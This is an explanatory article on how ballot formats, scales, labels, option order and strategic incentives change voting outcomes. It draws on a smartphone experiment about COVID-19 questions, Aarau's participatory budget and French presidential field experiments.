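Participants were 25 years old on average, 36 per cent were women, and they came from 22 countries. Each received 15 Swiss francs for up to half an hour's work, whichever options won, and the results did not affect them. Asked whether they had adjusted their votes to what they expected from others, 62 participants wrote an answer, and the researchers found one case of strategic voting among them. This is hardly surprising, since participants had nothing to gain from voting strategically.

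### The winners

Hausladen and colleagues give the COVID-19 winners by option number, and the supplement adds the colours.

| Question | Single-choice | Combined approval | Range | Modified Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: the greatest concern | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Intensive care: who should get a place | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Protection: the most effective measure | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lockdown: the worst problem it caused | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
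| Colour | Blue | Yellow | Blue | Red |

Kunz and colleagues list the answer options in two different orders, so it is uncertain which answers the results refer to. In their printed key, option 4 on the protection question is regular hand washing and option 3 is vaccination. By that key, 63 per cent of a young group in July 2021 thought hand washing the most effective protection, while 4 per cent chose vaccination. The survey screens put vaccination fourth and a healthy lifestyle third, which fits the numbers far better. On the lockdown question, the two lists swap options 1 and 4, so either mental distress or economic recession won three ballots and the other won the fourth.

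The lockdown question gets 0.75 for first place on Kunz and colleagues' outcome-consistency score, because option 4 came first in three of the four formats. The protection question scores 1. The intensive care question scores 0.5, as does the colour question, which the researchers chose as the neutral question.

The four formats differed less on which option came last than on which came first. In Kunz and colleagues' percentages, the same option came last under all four formats on the intensive care, protection and lockdown questions, and under three of the four on vaccines.

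### How close the results were

Kunz and colleagues also give each option's percentage on each ballot. For single-choice ballots this is a share of the votes. For the other three it appears to be a share of all the points, although the caption describes it as the share of voters who put the option first. The winner's lead over the runner-up, in percentage points, was:

| Question | Single-choice | Combined approval | Range | Modified Borda |
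|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 8.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Intensive care | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Protection | 47.1 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Lockdown | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Nine of the 16 leads are below one percentage point. On the combined approval ballot about vaccines, Kunz and colleagues score the three marks as 0, a half and 1. If the average mark was neutral, the 120 voters gave out about 300 points, so the lead of 0.1 per cent was about a third of a point. One voter moving the runner-up from neutral to approve would probably have reversed the result. Option 1 won only one of the four ballots about lockdown, the modified Borda ballot, and its lead there was about 13 points if everyone ranked all five options. Seven voters who ranked option 1 just above the runner-up could have reversed that result by swapping the two.

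The lead of 0.1 percentage points on the single-choice ballot about intensive care must be a tie or a mistake, because with 120 voters a single vote is worth about 0.8 points. The single-choice percentages for vaccines match 129 votes (41, 30, 24, 19 and 15), nine more than there were participants.

The two papers also report different winners for the modified Borda vote on vaccines. Hausladen and colleagues have option 4 winning, while Kunz and colleagues have option 5 ahead by 22.5 per cent to 22.2. They may have scored incomplete rankings differently. Hausladen and colleagues describe both the range and the modified Borda scales as running from 0 to 4, but under their own rule a voter who ranks five options gives the first one 5 points. The real scale was probably 0 to 5, because Kunz and colleagues use six steps for both, the colour ballot on the survey screens asked for scores from 0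 to 5, and the supplement's count of possible answers is based on six range scores.

The change of winner on vaccines looks solid. Option 2 won the single-choice vote 41 to 30 but came fourth on the combined approval ballot and third on the other two, more than five points behind option 4 on the range ballot. Single-choice ballots favour options like this one, which many people put first but few others liked. Intensive care was a near-tie on every ballot, and lockdown on all but the single-choice ballot, so changes of winner on those questions could easily come from a handful of marks.

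The two main texts and the 2023 supplement don't test whether the winners changed more than they would by chance. A different 120 people might have chosen differently, and the same people might have marked the same ballot differently a day later. Redrawing the sample many times, as Darmann and colleagues did with their survey on Styria, would account for the first possibility. The data needed for this are public, at an address given in the AEA RCT Registry's *How Voting Rules Impact Legitimacy* (2021). But nobody filled in the same ballot twice, so the data can't show how often a winner changes when the format stays the same.

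Hausladen and colleagues planned for 200 to 300 participants but stopped at 120. They justify this by showing that the average legitimacy ratings had stabilized by then, although the winner of a close vote could still change with more participants.

Hausladen and colleagues also looked for each question's Condorcet winner on each ballot and describe the results as similar. The supplement's list matches the winners in the first table in only four of 16 cases, so "similar" can only mean that the winners again varied with the ballot. The list's single-choice row must also contain an error. When the only data are one vote per person, the option with the most votes wins every two-way comparison, so it must be the Condorcet winner. The list has a different option on all four questions, including one that received 3.9 per cent of the votes on the protection question.

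### How often voters agreed with themselves

To compare one person's four ballots, Hausladen and colleagues reduced them to a **max-choice profile**. For each option, they wrote a 1 for every ballot on which the voter gave it the top mark, ties included, and a 0 for the others, in the order single-choice, combined approval, range and modified Borda. Suppose a villager votes for the library on the single-choice ballot, approves the library and the park, scores both of them 4 and ranks the library first. The library's profile is 1111 and the park's is 0110. These choices are consistent, because the two middle ballots allow ties and the other two do not. If the villager had ranked the park first, the profiles would be 1110 and 0111, and the choices would be inconsistent.

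Each voter can have at most one 1111 option per question, so the maximum is 120 × 4 = 480. The actual number was 32.8 per cent lower. That figure is a share of voter-question pairs, about 157 of the 480, although Hausladen and colleagues describe it as the share of voters who did not vote consistently. One voter could account for up to four of those pairs.

The number of 1111 profiles hardly differed between questions, while the numbers of some other profiles did. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that consistency is a personal trait that doesn't depend on the question. Similar totals don't show this, because a different third of the group could have been inconsistent each time.

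For the legitimacy analysis, the researchers sorted people into consistent and inconsistent voters, but neither version of the paper states the cut-off. The averages in the supplement fit a split of 77 consistent and 43 inconsistent voters. If "consistent" meant consistent on all four questions, those 43 people would have given all 157 inconsistent answers, out of a possible 172. That would be strong evidence that inconsistency is a trait, but the concentration would be remarkably high, so a looser cut-off seems more likely.

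The researchers' chart of profiles that occurred more than 25 times includes only one inconsistent profile, 1110, in which an option led on the first three ballots but not on the modified Borda ballot. So a good part of the inconsistency arose on the last ballot. Participants may have reconsidered by then, or they may have struggled with the ballot itself, which required them to select options and then rank them. They took noticeably longer on their first modified Borda ballot in the app than on most other ballots.

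The order of the ballots makes it hard to tell how much the format itself changed people's answers. On every question, every participant voted first by single-choice, then by combined approval, range and modified Borda. Hausladen and colleagues reasoned that people like to be consistent, so earlier ballots would influence later ones in any order, and that it was best to start with the easiest. The fixed order gave everyone the same experience, but it also meant that modified Borda, for example, was always the fourth answer to the same question. The experiment understates the differences between formats if people copied their earlier answers, and overstates them if people became bored or worked out what they thought along the way.

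Both the plan and the supplement state that the questions and options appeared in random order. But the analysis of voting times treats vote 13 as everyone's first ballot on lockdown, which implies that the order of questions was fixed.

### The link to polarisation

Hausladen and colleagues argue that the choice of ballot matters most when opinions are polarised. They support this with two measures, which they calculated after rescaling the marks to a range from 0 to 1.

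The standard deviation measures how widely a voter spreads their marks over the five options. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a voter who gives 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0 on a 0-to-4 scale has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one who gives 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 has 0.18. The researchers took the median for each question, leaving out single-choice ballots, where every voter's spread is the same. The question on protection had the lowest median, 0.395, and the question on intensive care had the highest, 0.447.

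To calculate **divisiveness**, the researchers took each pair of options, separated the people who preferred the first from those who preferred the second, and measured how far apart the two groups' average scores were. They then averaged over all pairs. If half the village scores the library 4 and the park 0, and the other half does the reverse, divisiveness is at its maximum of 1. If the scores are 3 and 2 instead, the difference is 1 step out of 4, so divisiveness is 0.25. The medians were around 0.6 for vaccines and intensive care and 0.45 for protection and lockdown.

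The question about protection scored low on both measures and was the only one with the same winner under all four ballot formats. Hausladen and colleagues therefore conclude that the result depends more on the ballot format when the two measures are higher.

However, the winner also changed on the lockdown question, which was the least divisive, slightly below protection. The colour question, included as an uncontroversial comparison, had three different winners across the four ballots, as many as the intensive care question. There are also only four questions to compare, so a single exception makes up a quarter of the evidence.

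Neither the standard deviation nor divisiveness measures polarisation very well. If all 120 voters gave the same marks of 4, 4, 2, 0 and 0, the standard deviation would be high even though nobody disagreed. Divisiveness compares opposing groups but ignores their size, so 99 villagers against one can score the same as 50 against 50. The protection median of 0.395 equals the standard deviation of five marks spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Any complete ranking produces those marks after rescaling, whatever the voter thinks. A third of the ballots in the calculation were modified Borda ballots, so the median may reflect the format as much as the voters' opinions.

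A simpler explanation is that one option on protection was far ahead. Option 4 took 62.9 per cent of the single-choice votes, and the runner-up took 15.8 per cent. Most ways of voting will agree when the lead is that large, even though the combined approval ballot cut the lead to 0.7 points. The participants also rated how polarised society was about each of the 20 options. Those ratings would have allowed a more direct test, but the researchers don't use them to explain the changes of winner.

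Better evidence that the ballot matters in divided groups comes from *Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2021), which Hausladen and colleagues cite. It reports three experiments with 5,820 people in total, in small, medium-sized and large electorates. Plurality voting and rank-order systems could lead groups to widely choose selfish options, while approval voting and the Borda count favoured fair or efficient ones. These results support the general claim about polarisation, but they don't validate the particular measures used in the smartphone study.

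### Which ballots people thought legitimate

After the colour vote and again after the COVID-19 votes, participants rated each ballot from 0 to 4. They said how far they agreed that they "would comply with the result and accept it as fair", and that it reflected their own and others' opinions. The average ratings in the Hausladen and colleagues supplement were:

| Ratings | Single-choice | Combined approval | Range | Modified Borda |
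|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the colour vote, everyone | 2.26 | 2.59 | 2.96 | 2.84 |
| After the COVID-19 votes, everyone | 1.73 | 2.60 | 3.21 | 2.74 |
| After the COVID-19 votes, 77 consistent voters | 1.57 | 2.62 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| After the COVID-19 votes, 43 inconsistent voters | 2.00 | 2.56 | 2.93 | 2.44 |

Range ballots had the highest rating and single-choice ballots the lowest in every row. Between the colour and the COVID-19 votes, the rating of single-choice ballots fell by about half a point (p = 0.000007) and that of range ballots rose by a quarter of a point (p = 0.04). The ratings of approval and Borda ballots did not change detectably.

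The published text appears to swap the COVID-19 and colour results when it compares how legitimate people found the ballots. Hausladen and colleagues write that, on COVID-19, people rated range and modified Borda ballots as equally legitimate, and likewise single-choice and combined approval ballots. In the supplement, these are the results for the colour vote. On COVID-19, the supplement shows range rated clearly above modified Borda (p = 0.0007) and combined approval far above single-choice (p = 0.0000005). The averages agree with the supplement, since the gap between range and modified Borda was 0.47 on COVID-19 and only 0.12 on colours. The discrepancy matters because Hausladen and colleagues suggest that range and modified Borda were rated equally on COVID-19 because people strongly dislike some lockdown measures but rarely a colour, while the supplement shows the two rated equally on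 colours.

The difference between the two contexts also has several possible causes. The colour vote came first, in the survey, with one ballot of each kind. The COVID-19 votes came second, in the app, with four of each. After repeatedly using three more expressive ballots, participants may have found the single cross more restrictive each time. The subject may have mattered too, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the order, the screen or the number of votes.

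Inconsistent voters rated range and modified Borda ballots lower than consistent voters did (p = 0.04 and 0.02), but they still rated range ballots highest and single-choice ballots lowest. The gap between those two was 0.93 for inconsistent voters and 1.79 for consistent voters. Hausladen and colleagues' headline claim that inconsistent voters find simpler methods more legitimate is therefore too strong. They suggest that detailed ballots feel like a burden to people whose preferences are less settled. The narrower gap could also come from people who didn't read the questions carefully, since careless answers make both marks inconsistent and ratings less distinct.

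To check whether people favoured whichever ballot suited their opinions, the researchers grouped voters by their views on each COVID-19 question and compared the groups' ratings of each ballot. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference, but the groups had only a few dozen people each, so a modest difference could have been missed.

The rating question combines complying with a result, thinking it fair and thinking it representative, so someone who would obey a result they consider unrepresentative has no good way to answer. Hausladen and colleagues defend the single question with earlier research in which answers about acceptance, fairness, trust and representation were closely correlated. But a ballot format could plausibly change only one of the three. A range ballot, for example, might make voters feel better represented without making them more willing to obey.

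Participants rated the ballots without seeing the results. The registered plan was to show them the outcomes and then have them rate the ballots a third time, giving 16 more ratings each. The published paper contains no such ratings and leaves the effect of a favourable result to future research. The ratings therefore measure how people feel about filling in a ballot, and those feelings may change if the ballot makes their least favourite option the winner.

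### The Aarau budget vote

Several of the same researchers later tried new voting methods in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents decided in June 2023 how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Residents proposed 161 ideas, 33 reached the ballot, and 1,703 people voted. Each voter distributed 10 points over at least three projects, a format called cumulative voting.

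Aarau also counted the votes in a new way, using the method of equal shares. Cities usually fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Equal shares instead gives every voter an equal part of the budget, here about 29 francs, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it out of their parts. "Wild bees' paradise" was the third most popular project, with points from 33.64 per cent of voters. It cost 20,000 francs, but its supporters' parts came to about 16,800, so the money went to cheaper projects.

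Equal shares funded 17 projects, while the usual count would have funded 7 from the same ballots, so the difference comes entirely from the counting method. However, the city had explained equal shares before the vote, and supporters of expensive projects might have seen less reason to back them. Voters might therefore have distributed their points differently under the usual count.

The Aarau result is not evidence about ballot format, because every voter used the same 10-point ballot. Pournaras and colleagues compare Aarau with 345 earlier budget votes counted in the usual way and find that Aarau's winners matched voters' choices 14.5 per cent better on average. But those votes differed from Aarau's in counting method, city and projects, and Aarau's projects were much cheaper relative to the budget. The surveys don't isolate the effect of format either. The share of respondents who preferred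 equal shares to the usual count rose from 54 per cent before the vote to 80 per cent after it, but both are ways of adding up points, not ballot formats.

In a smaller exercise in Aarau, the researchers showed 73 voters random pairs of the 33 projects and asked which of each pair they preferred. Pfasyl Aargau came first in both these comparisons and the real vote, but none of the next three projects in the comparisons was among the top five in the vote. This is weak evidence that the format changed the order, because each voter saw only some of the projects and there were only 1,682 answers for 528 possible pairs, or about three per pair.

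A stronger design was possible, because Aarau ran its vote on an extended version of Stanford University's participatory budgeting platform. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) describes how cities in North America have used that platform to offer voters a second ballot for research after the official one. Voters who consent mark the same projects again in a different format, which the platform can choose at random from several. In Aarau, this would have shown how the same residents use two formats on projects they care about, and random assignment would have allowed a fair comparison between the second formats. However, the official ballot would still always have come first, and the second would not have counted toward the result.

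## How scales, labels and order change the marks voters make

Range and approval ballots can each be designed in several ways. A range ballot may offer three scores or twenty-one, may include negative scores, and may use words instead of numbers. Whoever designs either ballot must also decide how to count a blank and in what order to list the options. Recounting existing ballots can't reveal whether these details matter, because it doesn't test how voters would have marked a different design. Much of the best evidence comes from French presidential elections, where researchers have invited voters leaving the polling station to vote again on an experimental ballot.

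*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with three range scales during the first round of the French presidential election in April 2012, when ten candidates stood. Of the 4,319 voters invited at five polling stations, 2,340 took part. Each filled in an approval ballot and one range ballot. The range ballot used a scale of 0, 1 or 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1, 0 or 1 in Louvigny, near Caen, and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. A blank counted as 0 on every scale, and this rule was printed on the ballot.

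Each town used a different scale, so a difference between towns could be mistaken for an effect of the scale. The researchers therefore weighted the 1,294 participants who gave a usable answer about their official vote, so that each town's sample matched the national result. In Strasbourg, for example, a Marine Le Pen voter counted 4.67 times and a voter for the Green candidate Eva Joly 0.29 times, a ratio of about sixteen to one.

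### How many levels

The table shows how voters spread their marks. It groups the 0-to-20 scores into three bands (0–6, 7–13 and 14–20), and the last row averages the figures for the ten candidates.

| Scale | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| 0 to 20, merged | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| −1, 0, 1 | 39% | 40% | 21% |

The first two rows are almost identical, so the extra levels barely changed the overall pattern. Voters also made little use of most levels, and about two-thirds of the marks in Strasbourg were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. Ten per cent of the marks were 10, which is often the pass mark in French schools, while 0.6 per cent were 19. Baujard and colleagues suggest that nine levels would suit most voters better.

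The 0-to-20 scale let voters separate candidates more finely. On that scale, 9 per cent of voters gave the same score to a candidate they approved and one they did not, compared with almost a third on the two three-level scales. But 8.9 per cent of voters in Strasbourg, which used the 0-to-20 scale, contradicted themselves by scoring a candidate they had not approved above one they had, compared with fewer than 4 per cent in the other two towns.

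*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) describes a better-controlled experiment at the 2017 election, in which voters at the same polling station received different scales at random. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, 350 people scored the eleven candidates from 0 to 3, and 311 scored them from 0 to 5. On the shorter scale, 84 per cent used the full range, compared with 65 per cent on the longer one. Nearly everyone gave some zeros, so most of those who did not use the full range had given no candidate the top score.

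Voters who don't use the top score have less influence on the result, which Baujard and colleagues consider a drawback of long scales. Sylvain Spinelli, who leads an association that campaigns for scores from −2 to 2, replies that such voters are choosing to abstain "just a bit". That defence is fair only if the voters know they are giving up influence, and Spinelli concedes that some may be confusing voting with marking schoolwork.

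The candidates' averages changed little because two changes in scoring largely offset each other. Among people who approved Emmanuel Macron, the share who gave him an intermediate score rose from 44 per cent on the 0-to-3 scale to 73 per cent on the 0-to-5 scale, which lowered his average. People who did not approve a candidate also gave more intermediate scores on the longer scale, which raised averages. The second change mattered most for little-known candidates. Jean Lassalle received 5 per cent of the possible points on the approval ballot, 10 per cent on the 0-to-3 scale and 12 per cent on the 0-to-5 scale.

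### Negative numbers and blanks

Adding a constant to every score, such as turning −1, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 2, should not change the result, because every option gains the same number of points, just as it does when Borda points start at 1 instead of 0. This assumes that nobody leaves a blank and that voters would put their marks in the same places on both scales.

Ten villagers score a library and a skate park. Four give the library the top score, three the middle score and three the lowest. Only two have heard of the skate park, and they give it the top score. The other eight leave it blank.

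| Scale | A blank counts as | Library | Skate park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1, 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | −6 |

Each mark a villager made is worth one point less in the second row than in the first. The library loses ten points and the skate park only two, so the skate park wins even though most people have never heard of it. Counting a blank as −1 restores the original gap of 7 points. Online ballots can make a blank even harder to tell from a real score. In the participatory budgeting experiment in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), participants scored 24 projects with sliders that started at 0, so an untouched slider looked exactly like a deliberate 0.

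French voters in 2012 used the scales in the first two rows of this example. After adding 1 to the Louvigny scores, Baujard and colleagues found an average of 0.82 there and 0.56 in Saint-Étienne. Blanks account for some of that gap, but the researchers couldn't say how much because many voters hadn't shown whether their 0 was a score or a blank.

Blanks can't explain all of the difference, since the share of top scores also rose, from 17 to 21 per cent. The approval ballots are further evidence, because voters are unlikely to leave the score blank for a candidate they approve. On the −1, 0, 1 scale, 73 per cent of voters gave every candidate they approved the top score. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, 53 per cent gave at least one approved candidate the middle score and gave no approved candidate the lowest. Voters apparently see a 1 out of 2 as support, but not a 0, even when 0 is the middle score.

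The 2017 experiment removed the problem of blanks by counting them as the lowest score on every scale, a rule that the ballot stated and volunteers repeated. In Strasbourg, 251 people scored the candidates 0, 1 or 2 and 247 scored them −1, 0 or 1, so the second group had to tick 0 to avoid giving a candidate −1. All six minor candidates still did significantly better on the scale with a negative score. The average score over all eleven candidates was 0.52 on the first scale and 0.66 on the second, after adding 1 to make them comparable. That is a rise of 27 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in 2012. The two elections and samples differ too much to attribute the whole reduction to the new rule for blanks, but a sizeable effect clearly remains.

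Even the winner differed between the two groups. Jean-Luc Mélenchon led Benoît Hamon by 1.22 to 1.09 on the 0, 1, 2 scale, while Hamon led by 1.28 to 1.21 on the other scale. With about 250 people in each group, that reversal could easily be due to chance.

Baujard and colleagues attribute the effect to voters' reluctance to punish candidates with negative grades. Earlier survey research had found a similar reluctance to use negative numbers when people rated their own success in life, where a negative number suggests failure and a low positive one only a lack of success. Voters did not show this reluctance towards candidates they strongly opposed, so Le Pen's average hardly changed.

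### Words in place of numbers

Verbal labels can specify whether the middle of a scale means indifference or mild support. In Laruelle's *Voting and expressing dissatisfaction* (2018), 850 people in the Alpine town of Allevard-les-Bains marked the eleven candidates of 2017 as "in favour", "neutral" or "against". This is the combined approval ballot used in the smartphone studies, except that a blank counted as "against". Participants marked an average of 2.3 candidates "in favour", 3.0 "neutral" and 5.7 "against".

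Laruelle also varied whether an "against" mark deducted half a point, one point or two points from the candidate, depending on the colour of a ballot that participants received at random. The average number of "against" marks was 5.6, 5.7 and 5.7 respectively. One citizen at a public meeting had asked why anyone should vote differently because of the points. In a binding election, campaigners would probably give voters a reason to do so.

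With the three marks counted as 0, 1 and 2, the average in Allevard was 0.69, close to the 0.66 for the −1, 0, 1 scale in Strasbourg and well above the 0.52 for the 0, 1, 2 scale. The day, the candidates and the treatment of blanks were the same in both places, but the towns differed and the participants had chosen to take part. The result is therefore only a hint that voters read −1, 0, 1 as "against, neutral, in favour".

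Laruelle then applied seven counting rules to the 850 ballots and got the same order for the five main candidates each time. She conjectures that the information a ballot collects matters more than the rule for combining it. Allevard is an easy case, though, because Mélenchon had both the most "in favour" marks and the fewest "against", so any sensible rule would have put him first.

*Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) describes a test of a longer verbal scale in Orsay, near Paris, during the 2007 presidential election. At three polling stations, 1,752 of the 2,360 people who voted officially also took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid. Participants chose one of six grades for each of twelve candidates to complete a sentence about what kind of president that person would be. The grades were those used in French schools, with "to Reject" added at the bottom.

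| Grade | Average number per ballot |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.69 |
| Very Good | 1.25 |
| Good | 1.50 |
| Acceptable | 1.74 |
| Poor | 2.27 |
| To Reject | 4.55 |

Only 14 per cent of voters used all six grades, but 87 per cent used at least four. A third gave their highest grade to two or more candidates, which a single-choice ballot or a strict ranking would not have allowed. Just 52 per cent called anyone "Excellent", while 65 per cent used the full 0-to-5 scale in Hérouville ten years later. That fits Balinski and Laraki's view that voters treat a verbal grade as a judgement with a shared meaning, but see numbers as weights to be added up and are tempted to exaggerate. Laruelle objects that one voter's "Excellent" may be another's "Very Good", and uses three grades for that reason. The different candidates in 2007 and 2017 could also explain the gap, and neither experiment assigned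 words and numbers at random.

Majority judgment, the counting rule in Orsay, gives each candidate their median grade, meaning that at least half the voters gave that grade or better and at least half gave that grade or worse. François Bayrou, Ségolène Royal and Nicolas Sarkozy all had a median of "Good". The rule breaks such ties by comparing the share of grades above the median with the share below it. Bayrou had 44.3 per cent above and 30.6 below, Royal 39.4 and 41.5, and Sarkozy 38.9 and 46.9, so they finished in that order. In the official vote at the same polling stations, Royal had come first and Bayrou third. Scoring the grades from 5 down to 0 and averaging them gives the same order as majority judgment, with averages of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5, so Bayrou's lead did not depend on using the median.

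The rule for blanks can also affect a median grade. At Orsay, a blank counted as "to Reject", and there was about one blank for every two ballots. Frédéric Nihous, the hunters' candidate, was left blank by 7.2 per cent of voters. Including these, 55.0 per cent of his grades were "to Reject", so that was his final grade. Ignoring the blanks would not have changed it, though the margin would have been narrow. Counting them as "Acceptable", a middling grade, would have reduced "to Reject" to 47.8 per cent and raised his final grade to "Poor".

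### When the first option sets the standard

Nihous and the other candidates appeared in the same order on every Orsay ballot, so the experiment can't show whether their positions affected their grades. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, model how position could matter on an approval ballot. Their voter reads the options one at a time and can't change an approval once it is made. The voter approves an option only if it is acceptable and better than the best option read so far, which acts as an anchor.

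Take a villager who could accept all three options but likes the library best, then the park, then the car park. The order on the page decides the ballot:

| Order of reading | Options approved |
|---|---|
| Library first, then the others in either order | Library |
| Park first, then the others in either order | Park, library |
| Car park, library, park | Car park, library |
| Car park, park, library | All three |

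The third ballot skips the park, which the villager prefers to the car park. This ballot is not sincere in the usual sense, although the villager is not voting strategically.

The order in which voters read the candidates can change the winner of an approval vote. Suppose two voters prefer *a* to *b*, three prefer *b* to *a*, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone reads their favourite first, they approve only that candidate, and *b* wins by 3 to 2. If everyone reads *a* first, all five approve *a* and only the three who prefer *b* go on to approve *b* as well, so *a* wins by 5 to 3.

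Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that the order in which voters read the options can change the result under any rule for counting approval ballots, unless the rule gives the same result whatever the voters do. Under any other rule, there is some situation in which one voter changes the result by casting a different ballot. The paper shows that the same preferences can lead that voter to cast either ballot, depending on the reading order. The theorem is about the worst case, and it allows each voter to see a different order. Order makes no difference when every voter finds only one option acceptable.

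The defence of approval voting against the charge that its results are indeterminate assumes that voters have a fairly fixed line between the candidates they approve and those they don't. In this model the line is completely fixed, yet the approvals still shift. However, the model's voter never returns to an earlier name, while a real voter with a short paper ballot can read every name before marking any.

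### Evidence on option order

If the model is right, an option should gain from coming first and lose from coming straight after a strong rival. California's city council and school board elections offer a test, because voters filling several seats can mark several names. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) found that candidates listed first won office four to five percentage points more often than they would have without order effects. An earlier version, *The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects*, also found that candidates did worse immediately after higher-quality ones, as anchoring predicts. It ruled out the possibility that order effects arise only because voters run out of votes before the end of the list.

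*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025), a larger study of more than 29,000 Californian local elections with randomly ordered ballots, also found that candidates listed first received more votes. An advantage for the first name alone doesn't establish anchoring, though, since voters who know nothing about the candidates may pick the top one.

Order seems to matter less when voters know what they are choosing between. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, one study of Californian elections found that order affected only minor-party candidates in general elections but all candidates in primaries. Another study, of the 1998 general election, found that some candidates lost votes when listed first. In the laboratory experiments in *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, a positional bias disappeared when the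 researchers used six real British parties.

*Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) examines ranked-ballot elections in Oakland and Alaska and finds that candidate order affected how people ranked the candidates. The effect had no consistent direction and didn't favor the first or last position. This doesn't refute the anchoring model, which describes approvals, but it suggests that findings about order on one ballot format may not carry over to another.

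Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals in online organisations whose members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Options listed first received 7.7 percentage points more of the voting power than otherwise similar ones. In many online votes, the person who writes the question also chooses the order of the options and may put the most popular one first, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of position alone.

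On a long list, position also decides which options voters see. In Munich's 2025 participatory budget, residents could "like" any of 459 proposals, in effect an approval ballot, and the 20 with the most likes went to the final vote. Hausladen (2026), in *Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting*, reports that the website showed proposals in random order by default but let residents sort them by number of comments. In the 2026 round, a single account wrote about 40 per cent of the comments, mostly on its own proposals and those of one other account.

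## When each ballot rewards a strategic vote

The 100 villagers choosing between A, B and C can often do better by voting strategically. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no sensible voting method can guarantee that an honest ballot always serves the voter best. His proof covers every ballot format compared here, but the strategy differs with the format. A strategic voter with a single-choice ballot votes for an option other than their favourite, and one with a Borda ballot ranks a strong rival lower than they honestly would. On approval and range ballots, voters decide how much support to give the options in the middle.

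### What the theorems rule out

The theorem for rankings also bears the name of Mark Satterthwaite, who published it in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state it for counting rules that always pick one winner from three or more options and let people rank the options in any order. Every such rule has at least one of these properties:

- The favourite of one particular voter always wins.
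- Some option can never win, however people vote.
- In some situation, a voter gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

No village would accept a dictator or an option that can't win, so strategic voting remains possible. In an example from Conitzer and Walsh, three voters cast single-choice ballots, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. One voter marks A, another marks B, and the third prefers C to B and B to A. If the third voter honestly marks C, A wins the three-way tie, which is that voter's worst result. Marking B instead elects B.

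With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true when the options fall along a line, such as sites for a bus stop on one road, if everyone prefers sites closer to their favourite and the village picks the median favourite, the one with as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other. A voter whose favourite is west of that site could move the stop only by claiming to want a site further east, which would take it further from their favourite.

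Random choice is a limited remedy for strategic voting. Gibbard proved in a later paper that a lottery can remove every incentive to lie only if every rule it mixes either depends on at most one voter's ballot or allows only two options to win.

Approval and range ballots need a broader theorem because they are not rankings, and a voter may be able to fill them in honestly in several ways. Gibbard's 1973 paper covers any procedure without chance in which people's actions together determine the outcome. An action is dominant if no other action would give that person a better result, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard proved that if three or more outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some voter will lack a dominant action for some set of preferences. That voter has to guess how others will vote before choosing a ballot. Vlek (2009) points out in *Allan Gibbard* that the theorem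 does not define an honest action, so it leaves open whether the best ballot is dishonest.

Both theorems show that strategic voting will sometimes help a voter, but not how often. With single-choice or Borda ballots, a strategic vote is easy to work out for a voter who knows everyone else's ballots. Conitzer and Walsh describe a simple method in which the voter picks an option to elect, ranks it first, and fills each remaining place with any option that can go there without overtaking it. In practice, the difficulty is knowing how other people will vote.

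### Which near-ties matter

One vote changes the result only when two options are almost tied. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, describes how a voter who cares only about the winner should use this fact. Let *u*ᵢ be how much the voter values a win for option *i*, and let *p*ᵢⱼ be the chance that a near-tie, if there is one, is between *i* and *j*. The value of giving *i* one more point is then proportional to

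*V*ᵢ = the sum, over every other option *j*, of *p*ᵢⱼ × (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)

Suppose a villager values the library at 10, the park at 5 and the car park at 0. They think that a near-tie has a 70 per cent chance of being between the library and the park, 20 per cent between the library and the car park, and 10 per cent between the park and the car park. Then:

- library: 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.5
- park: 0.7 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −3
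- car park: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.5

A single-choice voter should mark the option with the highest value, and an approval voter should tick every option with a positive value. Here, both would choose only the library. A Borda voter should rank the options by these values, which puts the car park above the park, even though this villager likes the park much better.

A voter who knows nothing about how others will vote can treat all near-ties as equally likely. The voter's best approval ballot then includes every option they value above their average for all the options, which Weber counts as sincere voting.

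### Single-choice ballots: deserting a favourite

In the 40/35/25 village, A wins if everyone votes honestly. The 25 B-first voters like A least, so they have good reason to vote for C, who then beats A by 60 to 40. They only need to know that B is in third place.

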